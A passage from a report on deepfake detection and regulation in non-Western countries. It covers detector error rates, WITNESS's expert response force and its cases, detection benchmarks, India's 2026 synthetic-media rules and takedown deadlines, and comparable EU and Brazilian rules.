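| | One tool, 10% error | Three of five tools, 10% error each | One tool, 40% error | Three of five tools, 40% error each |
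|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged (of 20) | 18 | 19.8 | 12 | 13.7 |
| Real clips flagged (of 980) | 98 | 8.4 | 392 | 311 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15.5% | 70% | 3.0% | 4.2% |

The rule turns a nearly useless warning into one that is right about 70% of the time when the tools are good, but it barely helps when they are bad.

In practice, detectors don't make independent errors. The five winning face detectors that Hazirbas and colleagues compared all wrongly flagged the same 38 real videos. Five voice detectors trained mainly on clean English speech could likewise all misjudge the same Telugu voice note, and their agreement would be mistaken for strong evidence.

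The rule could also keep compressed fakes from reaching the outside experts. WhatsApp-style compression mostly makes detectors miss fakes, so only one or two tools might flag a fake voice note. The Unit's staff can presumably make exceptions, but Raina doesn't describe any.

### WITNESS's response force

WITNESS set up its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 to help fact-checkers, journalists and human rights groups in any country who have a clip that nobody nearby can assess. The pilot drew on a network of about 40 research and commercial experts, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN).

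WITNESS passes a submitted file to several teams, which work separately with their own software. Some teams decline files that are too poor to analyse. WITNESS then rewrites the technical findings in language that fact-checkers can use and explains anything that might have affected the result. In a dataset of past cases, WITNESS labels each one "likely-manipulated", "likely-authentic" or, if the result was inconclusive, "inconsistent".

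Outside help can work well for a local organisation. When Logically Facts wanted to check a supposed call between the politician Swati Maliwal and the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee during India's 2024 election, WITNESS ran detectors from the company DeepMedia. It found several large spikes in the score, which it considered significant evidence of AI manipulation. Overlapping voices had troubled WITNESS's experts but evidently didn't prevent a useful answer.

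Fact-checkers sometimes ask for help even when they already know the answer. Wojciak and anlen report that fact-checkers requested a detailed analysis of an obviously manipulated video of Ibrahim Traoré, the leader of Burkina Faso, so that they could explain to readers how they knew it was manipulated. A percentage from a free detector would not have helped much with that explanation.

The experts also use methods that don't involve AI. They got conflicting results for a picture of a badly wounded Ukrainian soldier that pro-Russian accounts had used to link Ukraine's army to Nazism. According to anlen, they resolved the case by tracking related accounts and looking for other images in the same style.

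Some files are difficult for people to examine. One human rights group submitted footage so graphic that several experts chose not to watch it and relied only on their tools. The tools gave matching results in this case. If they hadn't, someone would have had to watch the footage or leave its authenticity undecided.

WITNESS describes the force's help as timely but doesn't publish typical response times. Each case takes several expert teams, so the force is too small to check everything, and a fact-checker who gets ten suspicious clips a day has to decide which one is worth sending.

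### Three opinions on two recordings

In April 2023, K. Annamalai, head of the BJP in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu, released two recordings attributed to Palanivel Thiagarajan, the state's finance minister. In the first, a low-quality clip of 26 seconds, a voice accused members of Thiagarajan's party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. In the second, a much clearer clip of 56 seconds, a voice criticised the party and praised the BJP. Thiagarajan called the first recording machine-generated and blamed the second on a "blackmail gang".

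Rest of World sent two audio clips that an Indian politician had called AI deepfakes to WITNESS's response force, which arranged three independent analyses (*An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes*, 2023).

| Team | Method | First clip | Second clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia | Human evaluation, then its own detector | Inconclusive | Authentic |
| University of Naples Federico II | Comparison with 50 minutes of his real speech | Authentic at first, then less like his voice | Authentic |
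| Reality Defender | Its own detectors and human experts | Very likely fake | Likely authentic |

All three teams noticed something wrong with the first clip but interpreted it differently. DeepMedia thought the voice might be AI-generated but found the recording too noisy to judge. Reality Defender noticed that several words were missing, as if voice-conversion software had failed to pronounce them. That suspicion is reasonable, but a bad microphone or heavy compression can also cut out words.

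The Naples team took a different approach. Instead of looking for traces of AI, its system measured how far the voice in the clip was from Thiagarajan's voice in three speeches on YouTube. A recording counts as authentic where

distance from the real voice < threshold.

The distance stayed below the threshold throughout the second clip but grew during the first. The team warned that noise could have caused the increase. Its reference recordings were clean, so even his real voice would probably have measured as farther from them in a very noisy clip.

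The teams' agreement on the second clip is more convincing because they used different kinds of evidence. Reality Defender pointed to broken sentences, natural filler words and changes of emotion. DeepMedia's detector gave a result with 87% confidence, and its chief executive, Rijul Gupta, argued that no text-to-speech system of the time could easily produce such a good southern Indian accent in English. Commercial generators have since produced fakes of Indian English speakers for the IndieFake dataset, so an expert today couldn't rely on Gupta's argument.

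Gupta's remark also shows that this case did not really test the tools on Tamil, because the second clip was in English, and Swarajya, an Indian magazine, quotes the first in English too. The three teams had a recording in the language their tools probably handled best, and the speaker was a politician who had given a talk at the Oxford Union. They still couldn't agree about 26 seconds of noisy audio. A village councillor speaking Tamil would probably have been harder to help. The response force had this difficulty with a local journalist in Venezuela, because there were too few public recordings of the journalist to compare.

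Speed was a problem as well. Rest of World's article refers back to events in May, so the public waited weeks for the analysis.

Annamalai later faced an embarrassing recording himself, which supporters of Thiagarajan's party called the "BJP Files". Swarajya reports that he dismissed it as pieces cut from a podcast interview and released a video that played the recording and the podcast one after the other. Listeners could compare the two without relying on a detector.

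### Khmer, Arabic and Bolivian Spanish

The leaked recording from Cambodia, in which a former prime minister seemed to order an assassination, is a better example of checking a suspected fake in a low-resource language. Some tools did not support Khmer, and anlen adds that background noise and heavy compression further impaired the models. WITNESS's experts also blamed missing training data for less accurate results in Libyan Arabic and Bolivian Spanish in 2025.

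But even a widely spoken language didn't guarantee help. Arabic has hundreds of millions of speakers, yet anlen wrote on WITNESS's blog in November 2024 that a supposed conversation between Sudan's army commander and chief of staff went unanalysed because the available teams couldn't process Arabic. A year earlier, the force had arranged an analysis of another Arabic recording, attributed to the Sudanese paramilitary leader Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, and judged it very likely authentic. The help a Sudanese journalist could get evidently depended on which analysts were available and what software they had.

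Experts couldn't determine whether a third Sudanese recording was fake, for a reason unrelated to language. The recording was allegedly a walkie-talkie transmission of military leaders ordering attacks on civilians. Radio sound covers different frequencies from the speech in the detectors' training data, so the experts chose to give no verdict rather than an unreliable one.

Wojciak and anlen say voice detection seems to be moving towards models that work equally well in every language, but the benchmark results for South Asian and South-East Asian speech suggest such models are still some way off.

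These cases suggest that what WITNESS calls the "detection equity gap" contains two separate problems. In Mexico, the right tool existed but the journalists didn't have it, so access to the response force solved the problem. In the Khmer and Arabic cases, experts with far better access than most newsrooms still lacked a suitable tool. Cheaper subscriptions would help only with the first problem.

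WITNESS has no measurement of the gap's size. Its *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that 36% of the cases its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force analysed gave no reliable result, because of poor quality, unrepresentative training data and similar problems. This isn't an error rate, because the force sees mainly hard cases. If local checkers resolved 90 of every 100 suspicious clips and sent in the other ten, a 36% failure rate would leave fewer than four of the original 100 unresolved.

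An inconclusive result is also different from a wrong one, and the 36% figure doesn't show how many conclusive results were wrong. In most of these cases, nobody except the people in the recording knows whether it is real.

### Six criteria and no pass mark

WITNESS drew on its experience to create TRIED (Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection), a framework for judging detection tools. anlen outlined its six criteria in the 2024 blog post. For the full version, anlen and Wojciak used cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and interviews with the fact-checkers who had asked for help and the experts who gave it.

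TRIED is a checklist, although it is called a benchmark. It has no test files and produces no score. For each criterion, the table gives one of TRIED's questions, shortened, and a measurement that could be used to answer it.

| Criterion | Question | A possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world performance | How well does the tool handle compressed files? | Both error rates before and after WhatsApp |
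| Transparency | Can users easily understand the tool's limits? | How often fact-checkers interpret its results correctly |
| Accessibility | Is it free or affordable for its intended users? | Price per check compared with a local newsroom's budget |
| Fairness | Does it work equally well for different groups? | Both error rates by language, skin tone and region |
| Durability | Does the developer test and update it regularly? | Share of fakes caught from generators released since the last update |
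| Fit with other verification | Does it support a wider investigation? | How often checkers reach the right answer with and without it |

The SAFE image detector has been tested on compressed files, but it misses almost every forwarded fake. A buyer who asked only whether it had been tested on such files would not learn this.

TRIED's questions are still useful to a buyer who insists on numbers. When the company Neural Defend advertised its results in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu, it had no false-positive rate for the last three. A newsroom in Chennai would have learned this before paying if it had asked TRIED's question about fairness.

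Some of the questions conflict with each other, as anlen and Wojciak acknowledge. If a developer publishes the details of a detector's training data, people who make fakes can use them to evade it, so anlen and Wojciak recommend describing the data only in general terms. A journalist in Phnom Penh then can't check the details, but a developer could surely reveal whether the data included Khmer without helping anyone evade the detector. Collecting more faces to make a tool fairer also creates a database that police might want for face recognition.

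### Tests on fakes that people really shared

A checklist can't replace a test on the kind of material fact-checkers receive. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) was an important attempt at such a test. It collected items that people had flagged as possibly AI-generated in 2024, either on social media or on TrueMedia.org, a free detection site. That made it smaller than the usual laboratory datasets but much more varied. Detectors did badly on it, although anlen and Wojciak note that open-source ones improved a lot after further training on similar material.

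Those fakes are now two years old, and TrueMedia.org closed in January 2025. Detectors have done no better in later tests. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) used more than 500,000 images made to resemble real conditions, and fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 60%, where 50% is guessing. *Fit for Purpose* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors from universities, governments and companies on political deepfakes collected from social platforms, and most of the detectors struggled.

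Microsoft, Northwestern University and WITNESS released a joint dataset in July 2025 that might have shown how detectors perform in different parts of the world. It has more than 50,000 items, and Microsoft lists an update from spring 2026. The designers deliberately took a few examples from many generators, including 250 images from each of 43 image generators and ten clips from each of 27 video generators. This is a sensible way to test whether a detector works on fakes made with new software.

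Roca and colleagues made 10,000 fake voice clips with 40 generators, then altered each one in three ways to reach 40,000. The clips can't be used to test whether a detector works on new languages, because the scripts all came from VCTK, the English collection that also supplied the real voices for ASVspoof 2019. Half of the clips last less than about 2.6 seconds, far below the length at which Dubbudu finds video detectors conclusive.

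Only the cases from WITNESS's response force have a real geographical spread. They are also the only part of the material that Roca and colleagues describe as containing authentic recordings, so any estimate of false positives would have to use them. But their labels are expert opinions, which the experts formed partly with detectors, so if a new detector disagrees with a label, the detector could be right. The cases marked "inconsistent", some of which were affected by gaps in language or context, have no answer to score a detector against.

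Roca and colleagues report no detector results by region. They also advise organisations against using the dataset to choose a commercial detector, because they can't stop companies from training on it. A newsroom in Dhaka or Accra would therefore have to assemble its own test. It could start with clips it has already resolved by finding the original, since those answers don't depend on a detector.

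### Who would use these tools?

Few researchers have asked ordinary people outside the West how they check suspicious media. For *Seeing Isn't Believing*, a study of "low-tech environments", Wasi, Priti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 73 people in Bangladesh. About 70% said they compared information with other sources, and 22% said they didn't verify it at all. Thirteen people (18%) said a deepfake had harmed them, while 44% weren't sure whether one had.

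The sample doesn't fit the study's title very well. Nine in ten respondents were students, almost all had higher education, and three quarters lived in cities. Only one lived in a rural area. People with less education or worse internet access may check less often, or may ask a relative or a local journalist, but we can't tell which from this survey.

Even these well-connected students may expect too much from technology. More than two thirds chose AI-powered detection as a way to restore trust in the media, the most popular option. Wasi and colleagues recommend building detection tools into social media and news sites so that people can check content in real time. At the error rates measured so far on Bengali speech and forwarded images, these tools would give many people in Bangladesh quick answers they had no good reason to trust.

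## Do new laws and platform rules close the gaps?

New laws close some of the gaps on public platforms, mainly by requiring companies to remove fakes very quickly once someone reports them. They do much less inside encrypted chats, and none of the laws below requires detectors to work equally well in every language. India is the best test case because hundreds of millions of people there use WhatsApp, and it has had one of the strictest laws on AI-made media since February 2026.

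### What counts as synthetic in India

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) amended its IT Rules, which govern online services, on 10 February 2026. The changes took effect ten days later. The law firm JSA explains in JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026) that they cover "synthetically generated information". This means a sound, picture or video that meets three conditions:

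- Someone created or altered it with a computer.
- It appears to be real.
- It shows a person or event in a way that people are likely to mistake for a real one.

The definition doesn't mention AI. *India's New IT Rules on Synthetic Media* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, King Stubb & Kasiva, concludes that it covers edited as well as generated material, so it would probably cover the manually edited video of Amit Shah's promise about quotas. Old footage with a false caption, the most common falsehood in BOOM's 2024 election fact-checks, would not be covered because nobody altered the footage. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* notes that the definition also excludes AI-written text.

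The rules also exclude routine editing in good faith. MeitY's FAQ, *IT Act & Rules*, gives cropping, compression, subtitles and blurring a face as examples. A detector may still flag such edits, as the false alarm over the blurred video from Georgia showed.

### Labels and deadlines

Some synthetic material is banned outright, including sexual images of children or of people who didn't consent, forged documents, and portrayals of a person or event that are likely to deceive. Services that let people make or spread synthetic material must use technical measures to block what is banned. Anything else that meets the definition needs a prominent label, or a spoken notice at the start if it is audio. It also needs permanent metadata with an identifier for the tool that made it, where technically feasible. Services can't offer an option to remove these marks.

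Before publishing a file, platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask the uploader whether it is synthetic, check the answer with automated or other tools, and label the file if it is synthetic.

The amendment also shortened four deadlines, which MeitY lists as follows.

| What starts the clock | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
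| A complaint about nudity, a sexual act, impersonation or a morphed image | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Other complaints asking for the removal of prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| General complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

The two-hour limit is probably the most useful part for victims of sextortion. The person in the picture, or someone they authorise, can complain without having to prove that AI was involved. The limit also seems to cover a non-sexual morphed picture, which image-matching services would not remove, but it would not clearly cover a real, innocent photo like the one from the birthday party in Pakistan. Victims also have to find the right form and make their complaint understood, which was already difficult before the deadline changed.

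Only a month after the rules took effect, MeitY proposed stricter labels in a draft for public comment (MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026)). The draft would require a visible label to stay on screen for the whole video, according to SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group. SFLC.in doubts this is feasible, because people can remove watermarks digitally. But a label that is part of the picture could at least survive WhatsApp's compression, unlike metadata or a tag that a platform displays beside a post.

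### Which duties reach an encrypted chat?

India's rules apply to "intermediaries", which include messaging services (The India Forum, 2026). WhatsApp therefore has duties under the rules, but it can't carry out all of those duties in private chats.

If an official orders WhatsApp to remove a fake, the company can take down a Channel post or close an account, but it can't search encrypted private chats for copies. If WhatsApp offers an AI photo-editing tool, the duties to label and mark the results should apply, since the company controls what the tool produces.

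The duty to check what users declare is harder to apply. It covers services that let people display, upload or publish material. That description fits a Channel well, but it applies much less clearly to a photo sent to six relatives. Even if a court decided that such a photo counted, the check would have to run on someone's phone, which would raise privacy problems.

The way WhatsApp usually handles photos might also conflict with the rules. The rules forbid services from enabling the removal of the required metadata, and WhatsApp apparently strips metadata from ordinary photos. The company could reply that keeping it isn't "technically feasible". WITNESS points out in *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* that the rules don't define this phrase, so the argument might succeed.

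An older duty could affect encrypted chats more. The 2021 rules require large services to help authorities identify a message's original sender in cases involving matters such as national security, public order, rape or child sexual abuse material, according to a government answer to India's upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2024). The October 2025 draft of the deepfake amendment explicitly extended this duty to synthetic material, according to Mondaq's *2025 IT Rules Amendment Regulating Synthetically Generated Information*. WITNESS reads the final version as adding such material to all the provisions on unlawful acts.

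WhatsApp challenged the tracing rule in court in 2021, and in 2024 it told the Delhi High Court that it would leave India if it had to break its encryption. Tracing would work poorly for deepfakes. One proposed method is to keep a hash of every message. But a person who screenshots a fake, or saves and re-sends it, creates a new file with a different hash and could then look like the first sender. Tracing also doesn't help recipients recognize that the file is fake, and it could expose someone who leaked a real recording.

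### Fake advertisements eight months later

On 19 October 2026, the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre warned the public about deepfake advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The advertisements showed Prime Minister Narendra Modi, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman and several state chief ministers promoting fake welfare schemes. Deccan Chronicle's *Deepfake Ads of PM, CMS Used To Dupe Public* (2026) reports that victims lost money through UPI, India's instant payment system, and that the centre's analysts had detected a rise in this kind of fraud.

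These should be some of the easiest deepfakes to stop. The advertisements were not encrypted, Meta reviews advertisements before showing them, and few faces are better known in India than Modi's. Deceptive impersonation is also banned, so it isn't enough for Meta to label such a video. The warning doesn't include the number of advertisements or how many others Meta blocked, so we can't tell from it what share got through. But it is evidence that the February rules had not solved the problem on the platforms where they are simplest to apply.

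A case from Brazil suggests one reason. In June 2025 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on a Facebook post containing an AI-faked video of the retired footballer Ronaldo Nazário promoting an online game. The Board found that Meta let only specialist teams, not ordinary reviewers, enforce its ban on fake celebrity endorsements. If Meta still worked this way in 2026, a reviewer in India could have recognised a deepfake of Modi but been unable to remove it.

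The three-hour deadline doesn't help much against fraud either. It starts only when an order arrives, and by then people may have paid. The fraudsters can also buy a new advertisement with a slightly different video.

It is hard to judge how well platforms follow the rest of the rules. Outlook Business' *Govt Grants Social Media Platforms Time to Integrate AI-Labelling Tech* cites an Economic Times report that the government would give companies time to add labelling tools before enforcing the rules strictly. Officials expect companies to show the government on request that the tools are reliable. But this doesn't require them to publish the results, and there seems to be no public audit of labelling in India like the ones Indicator and Rijsbosch et al. ran elsewhere.

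The rules also set no performance benchmarks for the tools, according to Mondaq's *India's New Deepfake Regulation*. A platform could presumably buy a voice detector that works well in English, run it on Bengali and Odia clips, and argue that it had taken "appropriate technical measures".

### Thirteen funded projects

The Indian government is also paying for tools of its own. In July 2026 the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told parliament that it had approved 13 "responsible AI" projects. Prokerala's *Govt strengthens rules to curb AI deepfakes* (2026) describes all of them as projects for detecting deepfakes, but this seems to be a mistake. Others in the same programme deal with gender bias in language models for farming and with making AI models forget data. Three are clearly about detection:

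- **Saakshya**, from the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) in Jodhpur and Madras, is a "multi-agent" system, in which several AI programs share the work of checking a file. IIT Jodhpur also developed Itisaar.
- **AI Vishleshak** is meant to improve the detection of forged audio and video.
- **IIT Kharagpur's project** is a voice detector designed to work in real time, which could in principle warn someone during a call from a cloned voice.

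A week after Prasada's answer, IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) described Saakshya and AI Vishleshak as tools the government had already introduced. Neither report gives the error rate, languages covered or public availability of any of the three projects, and there don't appear to be any public test results. The Kharagpur detector could be the most valuable of the three if its developers trained it on Indian languages and phone recordings, but it would need a very low false-positive rate because nearly all calls come from real people.

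Prasada also reported 6,650 cybersecurity workshops with more than 1.137 million participants. That is only about one participant for every 440 Indian WhatsApp users. The ministry also publishes printed and online material in several languages, which may reach more people.

### Does a three-hour deadline remove real speech?

The main objection to India's rules is that companies will delete lawful material because they have too little time and can't trust their detectors. WITNESS, which makes this argument in detail, warns that a platform could remove a real protest video because it might be synthetic, without having to tell the person who filmed it. A law against deepfakes would then produce the liar's dividend without a politician having to persuade anyone that the video was fake.

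A platform's incentives can be written as a short formula. Let p be the chance that a post is unlawful, L the cost to the company of leaving up an unlawful post, and C the cost of removing a lawful one. Removal is the cheaper choice when

p > C ÷ (L + C).

If removing a lawful post costs a company as much as leaving up an unlawful one, it should remove posts that are more likely than not to be unlawful. If leaving up an unlawful post costs 19 times as much, it should remove any post with more than a 5% chance of being unlawful. In the thousand-clip example, a clip flagged by the better detector had a 15.5% chance of being fake. At the 19-to-1 cost ratio, a company that treated every fake as unlawful would remove all 116 flagged clips, including 98 real ones.

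India's rules clearly give large platforms an incentive to remove material, though nobody knows how strong it is. A large platform that knowingly fails to act on unlawful synthetic material can lose its safe harbour, the protection that stops courts from holding it responsible for what users post. According to JSA, it can't lose that protection by removing material to comply with the rules. However, a platform that deletes too much will annoy its users.

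Satire is at risk for a similar reason. King Stubb & Kasiva note that the rules contain no explicit exemption for satire, parody or journalism. An obvious cartoon should be safe, because nobody would mistake it for a real event. A comedian who uses a minister's cloned voice to make absurd promises has less protection, particularly if someone cuts off the ending and forwards the rest. *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) raises the concern that reviewers can't reliably tell protected speech from a harmful deepfake in so little time.

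When an official orders a removal, the platform's own judgement matters even less. Many orders go through Sahyog, a government portal that lets agencies and state governments send removal notices to platforms. The government describes it as a way to centralise these notices. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) criticises the portal's lack of transparency and quotes the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, which expects it to become the country's main censorship tool. States are also issuing their own orders under the same removal rule, as the Delhi Home Department (2026) did in June 2026.

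According to Singh, officials reply that 36 hours was too long once something had gone viral. The argument is strong in some cases. The fake Bawumia recording in Ghana went uncorrected for two days, and a blackmail victim may have only hours. The government has also made some concessions. It dropped a requirement that labels cover 10% of the picture, added the exclusions for ordinary editing, and requires a written reason for each removal notice. A police officer who issues a notice must hold at least the rank of Deputy Inspector General.

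But the need for speed doesn't explain the lack of safeguards after a removal. A platform could remove a video within three hours and still tell the person who posted it, then restore it if the decision was wrong. WITNESS asked for notice and appeals in its comments on the draft, but the government adopted neither. Users can turn to India's government-run appeal committees, but those who don't know why a video disappeared will struggle to use them, and a protest video that returns three weeks later has lost much of its value.

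The way the government made the rules adds to the concern. The Internet Freedom Foundation says the rules contain broad bans that were missing from the draft it was asked to comment on, according to NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users*. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected references to the wrong criminal law six days after the rules took effect. In August, Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that the ministry might make its advisories and guidelines binding on platforms. It could then add new duties more quickly, perhaps with less public debate.

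WITNESS accepts very short deadlines for child abuse material and intimate images, where each further view does more harm. Limiting the two- and three-hour rules to such cases, and perhaps to clear impersonation just before an election, would keep most of their benefit and put less lawful speech at risk.

### Rules for generators and for candidates

The European Union puts more of the responsibility on the companies that build AI generators. Article 50 of its AI Act requires them to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable way, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Clearly artistic or satirical works need only a less intrusive disclosure. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May to give companies until 2 December to add the marks for generators already on the market. It is therefore too early to know how well companies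 comply.

This approach could help people far from Europe. WITNESS criticises India for leaving platforms to find synthetic files with unreliable detectors when the companies that made the files could have marked them at the start. The EU's duty also covers open-source generators, although people who run one on their own computer may be able to turn the marking off.

India's required identifier also contains less information than a full provenance record, because it shows which service made or changed a file but not what AI did to it. If a journalist uses AI to translate a real interview, the file could be permanently tied to the AI service, with no record that the picture is genuine. WITNESS adds that the rules don't require an open standard such as Content Credentials, so software in another country may be unable to read the identifier. The rules also don't prevent the government from requiring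 a company to link an identifier to a user's account.

Brazil regulates the people who benefit from election deepfakes. Since 2024, its electoral court has banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown has agreed, and has required labels on other AI-made campaign material. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose their registration or their seat. For the October 2026 elections, the court added a ban, running from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, on new AI-made material that alters a candidate's image or voice.

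That ban would address fakes like those in Bangladesh that showed candidates withdrawing on election day. The penalties give campaigns a reason to avoid deepfakes, which a platform deadline can't do. But they don't deter anonymous supporters or people abroad, and investigators would still struggle to find out who first sent a fake on WhatsApp.

### Do labels made for one country appear in others?

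Companies have some reason to use one system everywhere. Outlook Business reports that many large technology firms were already developing labelling tools globally and bringing them to India, though they had to adapt them to the Indian rules. Hidden marks probably spread across countries most easily, because a company can't predict where the pictures its generator makes will end up.

Visible labels are easier than hidden watermarks to restrict to one country, as WhatsApp may be doing with its label for Channels. A user in Nepal could receive a picture with the same hidden watermark as a user in Germany but see no label.

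Differing legal requirements could also make a shared system harder to build. If India requires its own identifier and the EU encourages Content Credentials, a small app may support only the system used in its largest market. Instagram and LinkedIn had a similar problem with incompatible formats in March.

### Moderation in languages other than English

A removal rule also depends on someone understanding the complaint. India now requires platforms to remind users of the rules every three months, in English or one of the 22 languages listed in the constitution. King Stubb & Kasiva see this as adapting the system to India's many languages. But JSA gives the wording as "English or any language", which seems to let a platform send the reminder only in English.

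The Oversight Board offers some evidence of how Meta treats cases outside the West. In July 2024, it compared how Meta handled two AI-made nude images, one resembling an American public figure and one resembling an Indian one. Meta had removed the American image and added it to a database that blocks copies automatically. When a user reported the Indian image on Instagram, Meta's system closed the report because nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours, and it closed the user's appeal the same way. Meta removed the image only after the Board took up the case.

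Meta told the Board that it had relied partly on news coverage when deciding which images to add to the database. This disadvantages people who get no news coverage, including nearly all ordinary victims. India's two-hour limit directly addresses this kind of delay, provided the company has enough reviewers to meet it. The case can't show how often such delays happen, because the Board selects only a few cases from a very large number of appeals.

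Warning labels also give little protection to people who can't read them, even when the detector is accurate. In a 2025 case about an alleged recording of politicians in Iraqi Kurdistan planning to rig an election, the Board recommended that Meta show its labels for manipulated media in the language each user has chosen for the app.

In *Platform Oversight in Practice*, Chala examined 147 of the Board's decisions from 2020 to 2025. The cases involved many countries but were concentrated in a few. A case's language was linked to the procedure it went through but not to its outcome. This is fairly encouraging for cases that reach the Board, but a complaint may never get that far if no moderator can read it.

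In their South Asian workshops, Gamage and colleagues also found that victims had trouble reaching the institutions meant to help them. Participants strongly preferred solutions that local communities help to run, rather than technical fixes designed elsewhere.

Better data would show how often moderation fails because of language. The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms report how many people moderate content in each official EU language, and how accurate their automated moderation is in each. Researchers can look up these figures for Maltese, which has about half a million speakers, but platforms don't have to report them for Hindi or Hausa. Since 2021, India has required large platforms to publish monthly reports on complaints and removals. Adding staffing and error rates for each language would be a fairly small change, and regulators could then see whether a platform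 can understand the complaints it now has two hours to answer.
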